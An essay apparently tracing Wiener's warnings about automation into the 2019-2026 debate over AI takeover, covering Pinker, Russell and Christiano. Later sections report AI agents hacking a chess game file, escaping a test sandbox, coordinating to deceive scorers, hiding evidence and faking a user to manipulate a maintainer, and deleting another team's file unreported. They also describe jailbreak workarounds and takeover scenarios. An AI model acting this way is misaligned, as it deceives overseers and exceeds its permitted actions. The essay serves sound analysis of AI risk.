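Wiener also puts the problem in religious terms. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, the Devil plays against God for human souls, although God made him and seems to be the source of all his powers. Wiener thinks an omnipotent creator could not play a real game against his own creature, because the result would never be in doubt. But an inventor can lose to his own creation because his powers are limited.

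This book returns to people with bad motives, whom the 1960 essay had barely mentioned. Wiener calls the use of automation for selfish profit or nuclear war sorcery. He spends longer on the "gadget worshiper", who likes machines because they are fast and never talk back. Wiener suspects that this person also wants to escape responsibility for a dreadful decision by placing it on a device that seems objective but can't be fully understood. He compares this to an army mixing blank cartridges with live ones for a firing squad. The 1960 essay treated a machine's obscurity as a reason to be careful about delegating to it, but that obscurity attracts the gadget worshiper, and better warnings would not put him off.

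Wiener also suggests a way to guard against misspecified purposes, for which the essay had given no method. People usually pursue a wish in stages, he says, compare the results with what they expected, and turn back if they need to. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He would hate to ride in the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric devices, unless it had a handle he could use when it headed for a tree. For translation, he suggests a learning machine that offers several versions of a sentence, with a human expert who chooses among them and teaches the machine. A medical machine could likewise pick out evidence for the doctor without completing the diagnosis.

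Like Samuel's test against the masters, this works only if somebody can recognise a good result, and Wiener says there are no experts in atomic war. The human critic also takes time, which had worried Wiener in 1960. He had no more faith in "failsafe" devices, which make a breakdown harmless, as when a faulty pump empties itself instead of exploding. He thought they were necessary but protected only against dangers that someone had already recognised.

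### Suicide and assassination

On 24 February 1964, *U.S. News & World Report* published a long interview with Wiener titled *Machines Smarter Than Men?* The first question was whether computers might someday get the upper hand over men. Wiener replied that there is "definitely, that danger if we don't take a realistic attitude". He attributed the danger to intellectual laziness, which might lead people to leave even the question of how to use the machines to the machines themselves.

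Shortly afterwards, Wiener answered a question about predictions that machines would become smarter than man. He said that if man isn't smarter than the machine, then it's just too bad. "But that isn't our being assassinated by the machine. That will be suicide."

He answered several other questions in the same way, allowing that the disaster could happen but naming a human failure that would have to come first. He said that thinking robots taking over the earth were science fiction, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to "Tin Mike". Machines might someday learn more than man, though not for a long time, and only because "we have ceased to learn". Asked whether they could declare war and doom all mankind, he replied, "If we let them."

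Just before the interview, the magazine quotes Robert Fano, the head of a large computing project at MIT, as saying that a computer may be dangerous in the hands of an irresponsible person, "just like a knife". This view is much simpler than Wiener's because it only warns about misuse. Wiener's lazy owner does not want to hurt anyone, but he stops making decisions and leaves them to the machine, which he could not do with a knife.

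The word "suicide" puts the blame on mankind, as Wiener had in 1954. It describes the disaster itself less well, because suicide is deliberate, while the people in his answers drift into disaster through laziness or cowardice. It also treats mankind as one person, though a few officials might hand the nuclear button to a machine and most of the dead would have had no say in it.

Wiener compared the knowledge of how to build such machines to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate, and did not think anyone could undo it. But he thought people could choose not to use it, just as they need not use a new weapon as soon as they have made it. He wanted people to use military computers to work out what would follow from pushing the button and, above all, when not to push it. He died the following month.

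### Samuel's comments of 1981

Samuel returned to the subject in March 1981, in comments on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", Wiener's article from the early 1950s. He praised the article as "level-headed" and contrasted it with Wiener's later papers, such as the 1960 essay. Samuel wrote that Wiener went on to develop "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and found it ironic that Wiener did not live to see how little reason there was for it.

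But Samuel also thought that the article was reassuring partly because it underrated computers. Wiener had not foreseen the gains in speed, cost and reliability, or chips with a million circuit elements on a square centimetre, and Samuel did not think he could have. He had also mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones. According to Samuel, Wiener had thought that computers could not store and process information, which had become their main use. Samuel thus kept the article's reassuring conclusion but rejected one of the main reasons for it, whereas Wiener became more worried when he gave up that reason.

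Samuel replaced Wiener's old reason with an appeal to the record. By 1981, computers had done a great deal of good, and the catastrophes had not happened. This is evidence against fears of early disaster, but weaker evidence against the fears of 1960, which were about machines that learn. Hardly anyone had yet used the kind of machine Wiener feared. In his talk two years later, Samuel complained that learning was still not noticeable in AI systems and that the standard handbook gave an embarrassing amount of space to his own work from twenty years earlier.

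## The line in the argument over AI takeover, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the literary agent John Brockman published *Possible Minds*, in which 25 contributors wrote about artificial intelligence, starting from Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. One contributor, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, thinks that fears of AI takeover rest on confusions. The note introducing his essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, ends with Wiener's remark that the machine's danger comes from what man makes of it, and Pinker quotes the remark again in his last paragraph.

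Pinker finds two themes in Wiener's book, a defence of the open society and a dread of runaway technology, and thinks they conflict. He uses the remark to show that the first theme prevailed, writing that Wiener's belief in the power of ideas "counteracted his worries about the looming threat of technology". In Wiener's own text, however, the remark reinforces Butler's warning about rule by machines. Pinker also quotes two darker passages, the one about the djinnee and another from the 1950 edition about a "threatening new Fascism" that would depend on the *machine à gouverner*.

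### Pinker's case

Pinker argues that norms and institutions determine how a society uses its technology, and he cites the history of free speech as evidence. Autos-da-fé took place when people wrote with quills, and Britain jailed Bertrand Russell for pacifism when the latest technology was the wireless. Today the most technologically advanced Western countries score highest for democracy and human rights. Their governments could have put a camera in every bar and bedroom long ago, but they haven't. Pinker's argument is a serious answer to the fear of a *machine à gouverner*, because that fear is about what rulers do with machines. It applies less to a machine that does something no ruler chose.

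On takeover itself, Pinker first separates intelligence, the ability to find new means to a goal, from motivation: "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People combine reasoning with a desire to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, gave them both. He adds that no machine will suddenly know everything, because knowledge comes from dealing with the world one domain at a time, at the pace of events. A machine that did want power would still be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people helped it. He advises against building a malevolent and tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer".

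Pinker credits Wiener with foreshadowing the problem of misspecified purposes, but he dismisses that fear too. In one example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge untested. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple instruction. He thinks working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. He also points to safety engineering, which has cut deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the early 20th century.

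The distinction between intelligence and motivation is sound, but it doesn't favour Pinker's side. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who fears losing control of AI, also makes it. As Field (2026) reports in *Sock puppets*, Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Intelligence no more guarantees goodwill than it does ambition. This distinction also weakens Pinker's answer about the dam, because a machine could understand exactly what its operators meant and still pursue something else.

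The safety record is better evidence, though it has a limit Wiener would have recognised. Engineers made factories and cars safer by studying accidents, which they could do because each accident left most people alive.

### What has changed since 2019

Pinker wrote that the AI systems of 2019 succeeded only at tasks where "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary". He called each of them an idiot savant that could hardly go beyond the problems it was set up for. That description no longer holds. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) mentions hundreds of mathematical results produced in about a month by the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of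 the company's codebase in September 2026.

Some of the other limits Pinker described have held up better. He said AI needed an immediate and precise measure of success, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, still thinks current systems fall well short of general intelligence. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) gives his reasons, which include the weaknesses of self-driving cars and robots.

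Pinker also remarked that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab or enslaving its programmers". No AI program has taken over a lab since, but in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from the isolated system where they were taking a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Their aim was a better test result, which is far from enslaving anyone, but no AI system in 2019 could have done anything close to this.

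### The brain in a vat and Butler's machines

The last step of Pinker's case is oddly close to Butler. Pinker says that a power-seeking AI could not build its own processors, power supply and robots unless "its human victims worked to give it control". He treats this need for human help as a reason not to worry, whereas Butler describes machines that conquer people by means of the same dependence.

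Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sides with Butler on this. In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he said that an AI working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" and play people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Field reports that Christiano gave an example of an AI manipulating people from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A Claude agent had put malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a fake second user to argue that its request was reasonable.

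People also help AI systems without being tricked, because they benefit from doing so. A company that lets a model write nearly all its code is giving it control over part of the engineered world for ordinary commercial reasons. Pinker is right that people could refuse, and a takeover that needs their help is easier to prevent than one that doesn't, but to refuse they would have to know what they were helping with.

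### Wiener as an early alarmist

Others, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, use Wiener for the opposite purpose. Russell's essay "The Purpose Put into the Machine", also in *Possible Minds*, takes its title from Wiener's 1960 essay in *Science*. It treats Wiener's warning as an early statement of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. Russell argues that a machine needs no instinct for power to resist being switched off, because a machine told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once it is off. He proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them correct it.

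Russell and Pinker quote different texts, which partly explains how both can cite Wiener in support. A person could accept both the 1954 remark, which is about where the danger comes from, and the 1960 sentence, which is about what to do before starting a machine that nobody can stop in time.

An article by Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old panics about technology, agrees with Russell about what Wiener thought and with Pinker about whether to worry. The article, later republished by Freethink, calls Wiener the original alarmist and treats Arthur Samuel's reply sympathetically. It says that Wiener's prophecies, like Butler's, did not come true, "but this time — like last time — it is different". The joke is a good reply to anyone who predicted disaster by a certain date, but Wiener gave no date in 1960, and he was warning about learning machines in charge of things that matter,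 which hardly existed until recently.

The 1954 line appears twice in *Possible Minds*, published in 2019. The idea behind it is fairly common in the arguments of 2026, but the executives and researchers who express it use their own words and do not cite Wiener. Whether they are right depends on which danger they mean.

### Misuse

The remark fits misuse best. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and they split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. They broke into a few of their targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

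Human hackers chose the targets, lied to Claude and wanted the result. Robert Fano had compared the computer to a knife in 1964, but Claude was more than that because it carried out most of the steps itself. It also had safeguards that the hackers had to get around, so its developer shares in "what man makes of it".

Such safeguards are imperfect. Gray Swan, a security start-up, attacks AI models with prompts designed to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of breaking the chemical safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4 per cent per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 50 times would succeed with probability

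1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 0.51

A low success rate per attempt protects less well against a patient person than it first appears to, although real attempts are not independent and a developer can ban a user who keeps trying.

### Delegation

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about how much people should delegate to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that people would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, opposed any "handover"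 of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he rejects, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

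Amodei's distinction concerns what people hand over, whereas Wiener's concerned whether they go on checking it. People can hand over a decision and still check the results. Supporters of handing over decisions often cite self-driving cars, which are fairly easy to check because anyone can count their crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. The crash figures serve the same purpose as Wiener's railway telltale, so a passenger doesn't need to follow the car's reasoning.

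Writing software is also a task, but some of an AI company's software is used to build the next model. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic called the way its models accelerate one another a "closed loop", EconoTimes reports. If people stopped understanding that work, they could lose control of AI development without voting to be governed by a machine. Wang raised this danger, and Amodei acknowledged it in his reply, saying that AI could improve faster than people can control if it builds its successors with too little supervision.

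None of them defends delegation in Wiener's sense. They all say that people should stay in control, while their companies automate more of the work that control depends on. Amodei accused his rivals of using "human control and agency" as a slogan without changing their products. Whether the same is true of his own company depends on how well its staff can still check what Claude writes.

### Agents that cheat

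Wiener's 1954 example of a chess machine that abandons the rules now has a close counterpart. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told OpenAI's o3 model to win at chess against a program it could not beat. In 88 per cent of its runs o3 hacked the game, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and it never won a normal game.

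Researchers call this reward hacking, a form of misspecified purpose in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Gray Swan tests for it by giving agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averaging the share of runs in which they cheat. The scenarios cover 11 environments, according to Faisal, and the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free space in file storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

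| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures are rough. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent, but that uncertainty is small compared with the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

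Christiano traces such behaviour to training. He helped to develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and Field reports that he and Hinton now call it a temporary band-aid. The method makes a model more likely to do whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can solve a task honestly 60 per cent of the time, and that a cheat passes unless the grader catches it and scores it zero. Cheating then scores higher on average if the grader catches fewer than 40 per cent of cheats. On a harder task that the model can solve only 10 per cent of the time, that threshold rises to 90 per cent. Heavier penalties would help to reduce only the cheating that somebody notices.

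Telling models not to cheat also helps, but only partly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions.

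Pinker replied to the dam story that a clever machine would understand what people meant. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the models often did understand. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, from The Decoder, describes an OpenAI model that raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, and an Anthropic model that recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, nobody had prompted them to cheat.

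### From cheating to takeover

Christiano thinks the consequences could be extreme. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth and people are powerless to stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as putting the chance within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. For the next year alone, he has said the risk is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. These figures are one expert's judgements and could not be produced by a test of cheating.

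When an AI agent cheats, its goal, so far as it has one, is to pass. Deleting another team's file doesn't show that it has a plan lasting beyond the task, let alone a wish to rule. To take over, AI systems would need lasting aims, the ability to work together and enough resources to defeat people trying to stop them.

There is some evidence on the first two. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that cheating spreads between agents. When agents worked in networks of 256, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. Many agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected by a reviewer. However, copying a neighbour is much less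 than conspiring with one, and agents in the first experiments had been told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which comes close to inviting them to cheat.

The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table count against the idea that cheating is unavoidable. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. But Christiano points out that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and change their behavior, so a test may understate how often they cheat. AISI adds that the same rate of cheating could do more harm as models become more capable. The tests do establish that capable systems sometimes knowingly act against their instructions, though no one involved wanted them to. This is a more modest finding than takeover, but it is still awkward for Pinker.

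### The developers' choices

A defender of Wiener's remark can accept all this and still answer that people are the cause, because developers choose how to score a model, how much to test it and when to release it. Ward observes that in each of a series of incidents "the thing meant to stop it was something a person could switch off". On this view, an agent that cheats is a badly made product, and calling it a rogue machine understates its makers' responsibility.

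Christiano largely agrees about who has to act. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, partly because their security is too weak to prevent theft. He also wants them to hold off "training bigger, smarter models" until there are better safeguards. He would have little reason to ask this if the machines were already beyond anyone's control.

But he also explains why the choice is hard. Each company can tell itself that if it stops, someone else will carry on, and Gibbs quotes his warning of a "race to the bottom among AI developers". So a company could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still go ahead itself. Constantin reports his view that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but that agreement would be hard to get. Most people have no part in the decision. During the November dispute, the AI scholar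 Gary Marcus complained that ordinary people have little say in which potentially dangerous products companies release.

The reply about developers therefore establishes who is responsible, but not whether a takeover could happen. If AI systems ever gained the kind of control that Christiano describes, it would still be a takeover, even though historians could trace it to decisions by particular companies.
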